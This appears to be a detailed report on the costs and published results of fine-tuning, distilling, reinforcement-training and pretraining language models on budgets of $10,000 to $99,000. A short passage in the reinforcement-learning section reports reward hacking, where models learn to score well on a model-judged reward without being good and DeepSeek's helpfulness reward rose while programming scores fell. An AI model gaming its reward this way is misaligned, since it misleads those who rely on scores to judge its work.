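A dataset of 100,000 examples with 2,000-token answers requires 200 million output tokens, which cost $500 at $2.50 per million. That rate is realistic for a mid-priced open-weight model. Thinking Machines charges $2.11 per million for GLM-5.3-Flash and $3.60 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

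The full bill is higher, because providers also charge for the text a model reads, and because some answers are unusable. The grader in *s1* marked 53.6 percent of the final 1,000 answers correct, so suppose that half of all answers pass. Suppose also that each question has 500 tokens, that input costs $0.70 per million, and that a judge at the same prices reads everything and writes a verdict of 100 tokens:

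- 200,000 answers: 400 million output tokens, $1,000
- the questions, sent 200,000 times: 100 million input tokens, $70
- the judge's reading: 500 million input tokens, $350
- the judge's verdicts: 20 million output tokens, $50

The total is $1,470, or about 1.5 cents for each example kept, which is three times the simple estimate. Banerjee and colleagues' costs were similar, at 1.0 and 1.9 cents on two tasks. Training an 8-billion-weight model on the dataset for one pass costs about $25 on rented chips, so the data is by far the larger expense.

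Harder material has a lower yield. *Socratic-Geo* (2026) reports that about 30 percent of its system's requests to the teacher produce a valid geometry problem, compared with 10 to 20 percent for other methods. The example above would cost $2,450 at a 30 percent yield and $7,350 at 10 percent.

The table applies the same assumptions to other models, with each model judging its own answers. The prices for open-weight models are what Thinking Machines currently charges, and other hosts may charge less.

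| Model | Output price per million tokens | Cost per kept example | $10,000 buys | $30,000 buys | $99,000 buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (open) | $0.84 | 0.6 cents | 1.8 million | 5.4 million | 18 million |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (open) | $2.11 | 1.4 cents | 720,000 | 2.2 million | 7.1 million |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | $5.49 | 3.6 cents | 280,000 | 830,000 | 2.7 million |
| Closed model | $15.00 | 8.1 cents | 120,000 | 370,000 | 1.2 million |
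| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | $25.00 | 14 cents | 71,000 | 210,000 | 700,000 |

The closed-model row uses the price of Claude 3.7 Sonnet ($3 for input and $15 for output) from a January cost comparison in *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026). That model is old, but *PACT* (2026) lists two bills for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 that are only 10 and 26 percent lower than they would be at this rate. The strongest closed models of late 2026 may well cost more.

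The average price of model use, weighted by tokens, fell 39 percent between October and November, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Part of that drop probably came from customers switching to cheaper models, which lowers the average even if no provider changes its prices.

The cost of a dataset depends as much on the length of the examples as on their number. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) reports generating about 840,000 short topic descriptions with Claude Sonnet for roughly $300. Agent traces, which are records of a model working through a task with tools, cost much more per example because the model rereads the whole record at every step. Shen and colleagues estimate that an average trace involves 749,000 tokens of rereading and 7,700 of new text. Providers discount text they have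 just processed, which keeps the cost to 3.6 cents per trace with the open-weight GLM-4.5-Air and 41 cents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Running GLM-4.5-Air on rented H100s would have cost 13 cents per trace, even at $2 an hour. Renting chips to run the model that generates the data makes sense mainly for someone who needs privacy or a model that won't change halfway through.

Processing training data can cost more than generating it. In *PACT*, generating the traces with the open-weight Qwen3-235B cost $45, and dividing them into segments with GPT-5.4 cost $55.

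### Recipes with published results

Stanford's Alpaca made the method famous in March 2023. The researchers started from 175 human-written tasks and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 instructions with answers, for less than $500. Fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-weight LLaMA on them cost less than $100. In a small blind comparison, the resulting model followed simple instructions about as well as text-davinci-003, although both models are very weak by current standards.

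By 2025, researchers were mostly distilling long written-out reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on their 1,000 examples in 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost $21 at the reference rate. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7 to 50 percent. Making the model reason for longer, by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped, raised the score to 56.7 percent, a further gain of two of the test's 30 problems. The $21 doesn't include generating the 59,000 answers from which they chose the examples. If those answers averaged 5,000 tokens, they would cost about $740 at $2.50 per million tokens.

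Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *OpenThoughts*. They built a dataset of 1.2 million maths, programming and science examples with QwQ-32B as the teacher, and trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on it. The model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 8 to 53 percent. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the dataset would cost $30,000 to generate at $2.50 per million tokens. The team also ran more than 1,000 experiments to work out how to build the dataset. Those would be far beyond a five-figure budget, but an individual doesn't need to repeat them because the findings and data are public.

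*SERA* trains a model to fix software bugs, and its costs are the best documented of any 2026 recipe. The teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, receives a randomly chosen function from an existing program and a vague instruction that it has a certain kind of bug. The teacher changes the code, then describes the change as a programmer would when submitting it. In a second attempt, the teacher sees only the description and tries to make the same change. The second attempt's score is the share of changed lines from the first that reappear in it. The method doesn't require anyone to write tests for the program, so it works on almost any code.

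Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on different amounts of this data and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs reported in Python projects. The costs below include training and assume that H100s cost $2 an hour each and that the teacher's answers are bought from its developer, Z.AI.

| Examples | Faults fixed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.4% | – |
| 400 | 33.5% | $37 |
| 1,500 | 38.9% | $138 |
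| 7,400 | 44.0% | $679 |
| 16,000 | 46.6% | $1,469 |

The largest dataset would cost about $1,900 at the reference rate, so a $10,000 budget could pay for it five times. Using a stronger teacher model, GLM-4.6, raised the score to 49.5 percent.

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, trained the same student model on 100,000 traces from a range of computer tasks, and it fixed 54 percent of the faults. Training an 8-billion-weight model on 10,000 traces took 160 GPU-hours. The final run used ten times the data and a model with four times the weights, so it probably took about 6,400 GPU-hours, or $19,000.

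### A thousand examples or a million

Muennighoff and colleagues' results are the best-known evidence for using small datasets. Training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000, while training on 1,000 picked at random or by a single criterion lowered AIME 2024 scores by about 30 percentage points on average. The small dataset was probably enough because a strong 32-billion-weight model had already learned most of the mathematics in pretraining, and the examples mainly taught it to reason at length.

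Larger datasets still produce higher scores. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6 percent on the same test, though it also had a different teacher. Guha and colleagues found that scores kept rising with more examples, and that models trained on their dataset scored higher than those trained on small hand-picked ones. In the *SERA* table, the first 400 examples add 9 points and the next 15,600 add 13.

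More examples help less when they are too similar. When Raoof and colleagues increased their dataset from 31,600 traces to 100,000 by having the teacher repeat the same tasks, the scores barely changed. Scores kept rising when a model first rewrote about 1,000 of the tasks into 21,000 variants. Banerjee and colleagues' models got almost all of their improvement from the first few hundred dollars of synthetic data, and one of them then got worse. A single 8-billion-weight model wrote all of that data, so later examples probably added little that was new. Someone with $10,000 would do well to generate a few thousand examples first, for less than $100, and to buy more only while the test scores keep rising.

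The choice of questions seems to matter more than checking the answers. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of removing bad answers, and none clearly beat keeping every answer. Nearly half the answers in *s1* were wrong. Shen and colleagues got the same results from traces that failed their check completely as from traces that passed. Guha and colleagues raised their scores by 4 to 6 points by choosing questions that a model rated as difficult or answered at length. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks, and the resulting models fixed between 0 and 32 percent of the faults in a sample from SWE-bench Verified.

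This suggests that a person could skip the judge and keep every answer, cutting the bill from $1,470 to about $535. But the evidence comes from maths, science and programming, where a model can still learn a useful method from a wrong answer. A model trained on a wrong answer about drug doses would learn the wrong dose. Shen and colleagues also think correctness may start to matter once a model has learned the basic skills.

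The most capable model isn't always the best teacher. QwQ-32B produced better students than DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on several of the tests. Of the five teachers that Raoof and colleagues compared, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest model and produced the worst students. One possible reason is that closed models often hide their full reasoning, so the student trains on only part of it. An individual may therefore get better results from a cheap open-weight teacher than from a more expensive closed one.

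### Where synthetic data falls short

A student model is rarely much better than its teacher, and it learns the teacher's errors as well as its skills. Shen and colleagues found a partial exception for narrowly specialised students. They trained a student on 8,000 traces from Django, a widely used web framework, at a cost of $1,300. The student fixed 52.2 percent of Django's faults and the teacher fixed 51.2 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Django's code is also public, so the student had probably seen it in pretraining.

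Human examples avoid this ceiling but cost far more. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that an online crowdworker's comparison of two answers costs $1.30, about 130 times as much as a synthetic one, so $10,000 buys about 7,700 human examples or nearly a million synthetic ones. Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every matched budget. Human data caught up on general helpfulness only at $13,000, and it didn't catch up on summaries at any budget tested. Mixing the two didn't help. A model scored these results, and models may give higher scores to text written by other models, but in a small check its judgments matched those of two human raters about as often as the raters' judgments matched each other.

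Experts cost more than crowdworkers. Suppose a lawyer charges $200 an hour and needs half an hour to write a good example. At that rate, $10,000 buys 100 examples and $99,000 buys 990. If the lawyer instead corrects a model's drafts in six minutes each, the same budgets buy 500 and 4,950. In fields such as law or medicine, where no program can check the answers and a judging model may make the same mistakes as the teacher model, expert time is likely to take most of the budget.

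### The dispute over distillation

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. Training on another model's outputs is itself legal, so breaking these terms is mainly a matter of contract, and the provider can close the account or sue. What counts as competing is less clear. A private model that sorts a shop's emails hardly competes with ChatGPT, while a general assistant released to the public probably does. The licences of many open-weight models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, have no such restriction, so generating the data with one of them avoids the problem.

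On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of industrial-scale distillation. According to CyberInsider, the agencies said this had involved billions of tokens and millions of requests to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI since at least late 2024. CyberScoop reports that the companies allegedly spread the requests across different accounts and platforms.

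*NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, in Intelligence Community News, notes that the agencies' advisory recognises distillation as legitimate and useful. The agencies object that the companies systematically extracted restricted capabilities to train rival models. China rejects the accusation. When the White House made a similar one in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. The recipes above show that it is standard, but that doesn't answer the complaint about disguised accounts and broken terms.

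The dispute also affects people who never use an American model. Z.AI makes the GLM models used as teachers in both *SERA* and *OpenThoughts-Agent*, and Moonshot makes Kimi. If the accusations are true, anyone who distils from these models may indirectly acquire some of the American models' abilities without agreeing to an American company's terms.

One person's budget is closer to the alleged scale than the word "industrial" suggests. The worked example uses 400 million output tokens for its answers. At $15 per million output tokens, $30,000 buys 2 billion from a closed model and $99,000 buys 6.6 billion. The six companies' total over almost two years may be many times larger, since "billions" is vague. Still, a provider could not tell a large personal project from part of such a campaign by token count alone. It would have to look at the pattern of accounts and the content of the requests.

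## Training by trial and reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to questions, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This needs only the questions and a way to score answers, whereas fine-tuning on examples requires a person or another model to write the answers. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can do the scoring.

### How a score changes the weights

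Most current projects use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close relative. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes a group of answers to each problem in a batch. Some randomness in choosing tokens makes the answers differ.
2. A checking program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average of its group.
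4. The optimiser adjusts the weights so that the tokens of above-average answers become more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

The size of the push depends on the answer's advantage, A:

A = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If seven are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65. An answer with the rarer result always has a stronger effect on training. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

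GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a sensible step in a wrong answer also becomes less likely. These errors tend to average out over many answers. GRPO also limits how far one training update can change a token's probability, and it usually adds a penalty for moving far from an earlier version of the model.

DeepSeek made the approach famous in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model without any example solutions. At each step, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

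### Why generation is expensive

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight, a third of what full fine-tuning takes. It still tends to cost more, because a model produces an answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read all the weights from memory for each token. For a model with 8 billion weights, an H100 takes about 5 milliseconds to read them and less than a fiftieth of a millisecond to do the arithmetic. Generating many answers at once lets the chip use each reading for all of them, but every unfinished answer takes up memory of its own. In training, the whole answer already exists, so the chip can process all of the answer's tokens together.

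Take a run with 2,000 problems, 16 answers per problem, 4,000 tokens per answer and five passes over the problems:

2,000 x 16 x 4,000 x 5 = 640 million tokens

The model generates all of these tokens and then trains on them. If one H100 generates 5,000 tokens per second with an 8-billion-weight model (about 8 percent utilisation), generation takes 36 GPU-hours and costs $107 at the reference rate. Training with LoRA takes 14 GPU-hours and costs $43. On Tinker, Thinking Machines charges $0.60 per million generated tokens for Qwen3-8B and $0.44 per million trained, so the same run costs $384 for generation and $282 for training. The totals below also include reading the questions, at 200 tokens each.

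| Model and method | Generation | Training | Total | Runs for $10,000 | For $30,000 | For $99,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, rented H100s, LoRA | $107 | $43 | $150 | 65 | 200 | 650 |
| Qwen3-8B, Tinker | $384 | $282 | $690 | 14 | 43 | 144 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, Tinker | $1,350 | $3,570 | $5,100 | 1 | 5 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.6, Tinker | $3,510 | $3,100 | $6,800 | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Tinker | $16,000 | $20,480 | $37,700 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

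Generation isn't always the largest cost. Tinker offers GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro only in versions that accept very long texts, and those cost more to train. But generation has become a larger share of the cost this year. Huynh notes that Tinker raised generation prices by about half in July, far more than it raised training prices.

Answer length has the largest effect on the computing needed. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) explains that the computing for generation grows in proportion to the number of problems and answers, but roughly with the square of answer length once answers are long, because the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. To avoid this, the paper proposes training on short stretches of reasoning linked by summaries. R1-Zero's answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later twice that. With answers of 32,000 tokens, the Qwen3-8B run on Tinker would cost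 over $5,000.

Checking answers can also be slow. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a 7-billion-weight model learned to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tests whether a program provably meets its specification. The planned training made 30 passes over 618 tasks, with eight answers per task each time, so the verifier would have to run almost 150,000 times. Eight rented A100s may be idle during those runs.

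### What published runs have cost

The cheapest well-known example is *TinyZero*, by Pan, Zhang and colleagues, from January 2025. They trained a 3-billion-weight model on two A100s to multiply and to play Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The training cost less than $30, and the model began to check its own work and search through alternatives. A model with 0.5 billion weights failed to learn this. The project showed that the method works on a tiny budget, but a model that plays Countdown has little practical use.

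In early 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues made DeepScaleR by training a 1.5-billion-weight model, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, on 40,000 competition problems. The training took 3,800 A100-hours and cost $4,500. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8 to 43.1 percent, and its average over five maths tests rose from 48.9 to 57.0. The team estimated that copying R1's settings directly would have taken at least 70,000 A100-hours, even for such a small model. They avoided most of that computing by starting from the distilled model and raising the limit on answer length in stages.

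Small runs from 2026 cost much less. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on 5,000 maths problems took 2.6 hours on eight workstation-class GPUs (21 GPU-hours, or $62 at the reference rate). *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) lists five 80-step runs that each took 8 to 18 H100-hours, or $24 to $54.

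*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) used a single four-GPU machine to train Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions with a search tool. On average, the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one rose from 9.2 percent to between 27.1 and 30.7 percent, depending on the reward. The best run reached 35.2 percent. The model had never trained on six of the seven test sets.

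In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested models from published projects on six maths tests and worked out what each had cost to train, partly by estimating from the training scripts. The last column of the table gives each model's average score.

| Starting model | Project | Cost | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SimpleRL-Zoo | $200 | 18.2 → 28.7% |
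| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | $600 | 35.1 → 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | $6,300 | 35.1 → 48.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | General-Reasoner | $4,600 | 28.2 → 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SimpleRL-Zoo | $5,737 | 35.3 → 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | $103,000 | 35.3 → 43.6% |

All but the last of these fit the $10,000 budget. The scores are rough, though. Akgül and colleagues measured DeepScaleR's starting model at 9.2 percent on AIME 2024, a third of what Luo and colleagues reported, and found that training made the model slightly worse. A tighter limit on answer length could explain the gap, since reasoning models often need thousands of tokens to reach an answer.

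### DeepSeek's bill for R1

Training R1 itself would exceed even the largest budget. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a total cost of $294,000, assuming $2 per hour for an H800: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating fine-tuning data and $82,000 for R1. At the reference rate of $3 per hour, R1's 41,000 GPU-hours would cost $123,000 and R1-Zero's 101,000 would cost another $303,000.

Neither figure includes the cost of the model that DeepSeek started from, which was about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. An individual could download that model for free but would have more trouble getting enough chips. DeepSeek used 512 at once, and by the 12-byte rule, full fine-tuning of a model with 671 billion weights needs about 8,000 GB of GPU memory, or 100 H100s.

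### New ability, or better use of an old one?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use the ones it has more reliably. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time is nearly useless on a single attempt, but it has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256). Training that raises the success rate per attempt from 2 to 60 percent makes the model far more useful in practice but hardly changes its pass@256.

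In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better on one attempt across maths, programming and visual reasoning, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, an original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than the trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because among the hardest school-level problems that the original model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one answer with valid reasoning. They found that distillation, by contrast, can give a model new reasoning patterns.

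Later work supports their view for short runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a small model got right only after training, but the original model solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts. Much of the gain from short training came from better formatting. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise found that training changed the model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

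Akgül and colleagues compared trained models with the originals token by token. The models disagreed at only 1 to 4 percent of positions, where the trained model's choice ranked, on average, about second among the original's options. Making only those substitutions in the original model's answers reproduced the trained model's score. This is good evidence that the changes are small, but weaker evidence that they add nothing. In a 4,000-token answer, 2 percent is 80 choices, and the original model might almost never get them all right in the same answer.

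Some of the evidence is weaker than it sounds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and calls this result "decisive". But the pass@64 values match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, a difference of one problem.

One of several replies to Yue and colleagues is that a falling pass@k can hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that during training the model learned to solve some problems that the original had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. They attribute the losses to overtraining on problems the model can already solve. Between the fifth and twentieth training passes, pass@1 rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2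 to 70.6 percent. Stopping after five passes would have saved three quarters of the bill and left a model that could solve a wider range of problems.

Model size also matters. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), the original 7-billion-weight model caught up with its trained version on AIME as the number of attempts increased, but the original 32-billion-weight model did not.

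The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from longer training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used programming problems that the original model never solved. The model first received partial credit for each test its code passed, then credit only for passing all of them. For about 450 steps it succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. Then it suddenly found the key strategy and ended up solving nearly all the problems, which is hard to describe as better use of an existing ability. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2,000 more steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. Training this long is expensive. At 32 problems per step, the worked example above lasts only 312 steps, too few to reach the breakthrough in *RL Grokking Recipe*.

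The 2026 results suggest that each side is right about some cases. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) finds that training on easy and hard problems together mostly improves performance on the easy ones. Training on hard problems does more to extend what a model can solve, but long training on them makes the model forget how to solve easier ones. This forgetting can hide the gains in subjects the model already knows well, such as mathematics, and does less harm in unfamiliar ones. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning straight after pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but mostly improved reliability when the model had first learned from solutions to the same questions.

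According to *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), the result of training depends on how many groups of answers contain a success with the new behaviour. Below a threshold, training strengthens the model's existing behaviour. Above it, the model learns the new behaviour and applies it widely. The experiments covered one kind of decision in an artificial world, so the threshold may not apply elsewhere, but the explanation fits the formula for the advantage.

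For a five-figure project on a familiar subject, it is safest to assume that reinforcement learning will make a model more reliable at tasks it can already do some of the time. This can still be very useful, because most users won't read through 256 answers to find a correct one.

### Which goals suit an individual

A good task is narrow, the model already gets it right some of the time, and its answers can be checked automatically at little cost. Examples include writing database queries (a program can run them and compare the results), extracting figures from invoices whose correct values are on file, and writing code that comes with tests.

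The starting success rate is easy to measure before training. Sampling 64 answers to each of 100 problems, at 4,000 tokens per answer, costs about $15 with Qwen3-8B on Tinker. At a success rate of 20 percent, 97 percent of groups of 16 answers contain at least one correct answer. At 1 percent, only 15 percent do, and most of the money is spent on groups from which the model learns nothing. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four methods failed on a task the model never solved, but all four worked on a version with a starting success rate of about 20 percent.

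If the model never succeeds, a few worked examples can help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of the models' ability, then applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Part of this gain comes from distillation, but the teacher's solutions would cost an individual very little. Partial credit also helps. The small search agent did worst when it was rewarded only for exact matches, even on a test that counted only exact matches.

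An individual may also be able to skip reinforcement learning. Akgül and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 150 problems, kept 50 problems with both right and wrong answers, and trained a LoRA adapter once on the tokens where the original model was least certain. This cost $5 for Qwen2.5-7B and raised its average score from 35.1 to 47.2 percent, nearly as much as the $6,300 run in the table. They tested the method only on mathematics, but at $5 it is worth trying before reinforcement learning.

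Reinforcement learning is a poor choice for writing, advice and other work that no program can check. Another model can do the scoring, but training then tends to produce answers that score well without being good, a problem called reward hacking. DeepSeek saw its helpfulness reward rise while the model's programming scores fell, and used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. The gains can also be small. In *R2-Write* (2026), fine-tuning on good examples took 40 GPU-hours and brought an 8-billion-weight model's score on a writing test to 80.3. Reinforcement learning then took 580 A100-hours, about $950 at current prices, and raised the score to 82.0.

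Large software projects are also difficult to train on, because their automatic tests can take so long that the chips sit idle. Guo and colleagues give this as the reason DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering. An individual who rents chips by the hour would do better to choose tasks that a program can check in seconds.

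## Pretraining a small model from nothing

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both start from a model that a company has already pretrained. An individual can also pretrain a small model from random weights on rented chips. Public datasets with trillions of tokens of cleaned web text are free, so computing is the main expense.

### How large a model each budget trains

Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so a person with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more training text. For $10,000, they could train a model with 60 billion weights on 13 billion tokens, or one with 1 billion weights on 790 billion tokens. The larger model would have too little training text to make use of its size, and the smaller one would have too few weights to learn everything in its text.

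In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens to find the best balance between model size and training data. They concluded that the two should grow together, in practice at about 20 tokens per weight. To check this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had four times the weights and a quarter of the data, and beat it on a wide range of tests. Most large models of the time were far from this balance. *Agentic Large Language Models* puts Gopher and OpenAI's GPT-3 at only one or two tokens per weight, and attributes this to a 2020 scaling rule extrapolated from the early part of training runs.

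The best ratio hardly changes with the budget, and the reason lies in the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results. For N weights and D tokens:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks with more data. For a fixed compute C, D equals C/(6N). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) substitutes this into the formula and solves for the N with the lowest loss, which leads to:

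D/N = (βB/αA)^(2/(α+β)) x (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

In experiments, α and β are almost equal, so the last exponent is close to zero and the ratio barely depends on C. If α and β are both 0.35 and B is 2.85 times A, the ratio is 20.

With D = 20N, the compute C is 120 x N², so N is the square root of C/120. The table applies this formula to the three budgets and adds a model of 1.5 billion weights trained on as many tokens as the money can buy.

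| | $10,000 | $30,000 | $99,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (FLOP) | 4.7 x 10^21 | 1.4 x 10^22 | 4.7 x 10^22 |
| Weights, at 20 tokens each | 6.3 billion | 11 billion | 20 billion |
| Tokens, at 20 per weight | 126 billion | 218 billion | 396 billion |
| Tokens for a 1.5-billion-weight model | 530 billion | 1.6 trillion | 5.2 trillion |
| Tokens per weight for that model | 350 | 1,050 | 3,500 |

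Model size grows with the square root of the budget, so ten times the money trains a model only about three times as large. If computing costs three times as much as expected, the model shrinks by a factor of only 1.7. Someone who keeps half of the $10,000 for tests and failed runs can still train a model with 4.4 billion weights on 89 billion tokens.

Nor does the ratio have to be exact. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) estimates how much the loss rises, as a fraction, when a developer uses τ tokens per weight instead of 20 at the same compute:

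increase = 0.023 x (ln √(20/τ))²

At 10 or 40 tokens per weight, the increase is only 0.3 percent.

### Training a small model for longer

The 1.5-billion-weight model in the table is far from the optimum. $10,000 trains it on 350 tokens per weight, and the formula predicts a loss about 5 percent higher than that of the 6.3-billion-weight model. At a loss of around 2, this means it assigns the correct next token roughly a tenth less probability. The formula comes from points read off a plot in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, so it is a rough guide at 350 tokens per weight and probably useless at 3,500.

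People accept the higher loss because a small model is cheaper to run. The 1.5-billion-weight model needs less than a quarter of the larger model's computing for every token it writes. In 16-bit form it takes up 3 gigabytes instead of 13, which is small enough for a recent phone. The developer pays for training once but pays to run the model for every answer, so extra training makes more sense the more people use the model. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on roughly 1,900 tokens per weight, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. The same reasoning applies to an individual who wants to put a model into a phone app. Someone who only wants the lowest loss for the money should stay closer to 20 tokens per weight.

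### nanochat and the falling price of GPT-2

Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, released a small pretraining program called nanochat in October 2025. It covers every step from splitting text into tokens to a chat page in the browser. The user chooses the number of layers, and the program works out the other settings. At the release, Willison (2025) wrote that four hours of training on eight rented H100s, which cost about $100, produced a model that could just about hold a conversation. Twelve hours produced one slightly better than GPT-2, the 1.5-billion-weight model OpenAI trained in 2019.

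By the end of January 2026, Karpathy had trained a model in three hours, for $73, that slightly outscored GPT-2 on the CORE benchmark. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* compares this with about $43,000 for GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at $8 per chip-hour. CORE is a set of 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning on which random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. GPT-2 scores 0.2565, and Karpathy's model scored 0.2585. The cost of reaching GPT-2's score had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

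The cheaper chip-hour explains little of this. By Karpathy's figures, OpenAI paid for 5,376 chip-hours at $8 and Karpathy for 24 at $3, so the hourly price accounts for a factor of 2.7 and the smaller number of hours for a factor of 220. That second factor combines several changes:

- An H100 does far more calculation per hour than the 2019 chip.
- Newer software keeps the chip busier. The January run used 4.33 x 10^19 FLOP in 3.04 hours, which is about 50 percent utilisation.
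- An optimiser called Muon replaces Adam for the large weight matrices. It evens out each adjustment so that a few directions of change don't dominate the rest.
- Three of every four layers relate each token only to the previous 1,024 tokens, which saves calculation.
- The training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value.

The project's *Leaderboard* records how long each new version must train on eight H100s to match GPT-2. Its later entries show how much time individual changes save. The table gives the cost of these runs at the reference rate.

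| Date in 2026 | Main change | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | First entry | 3.04 | $73 |
| 2 February | 8-bit arithmetic for most layers | 2.91 | $70 |
| 5 February | Batches of a million tokens instead of half a million | 2.76 | $66 |
| 3 March | New dataset, Nvidia's ClimbMix | 2.02 | $48 |
| 9 March | Changes found by an AI agent | 1.80 | $43 |
| 14 March | More changes of the same kind | 1.65 | $40 |

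Better training text saved more than any other single step. Karpathy had tried three other datasets without success before a contributor suggested ClimbMix. The March entries also involved less human work. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy had an AI agent test changes on a 12-layer model, and that about 20 of them together made the larger model train 11 percent faster. The software company Apidog credits the same system with the 1.65-hour entry. An automated system from the company Recursive has since gone further on a related benchmark, reaching the community's best loss 1.3 times as fast, according to a conference slide from AI Engineer (2026).

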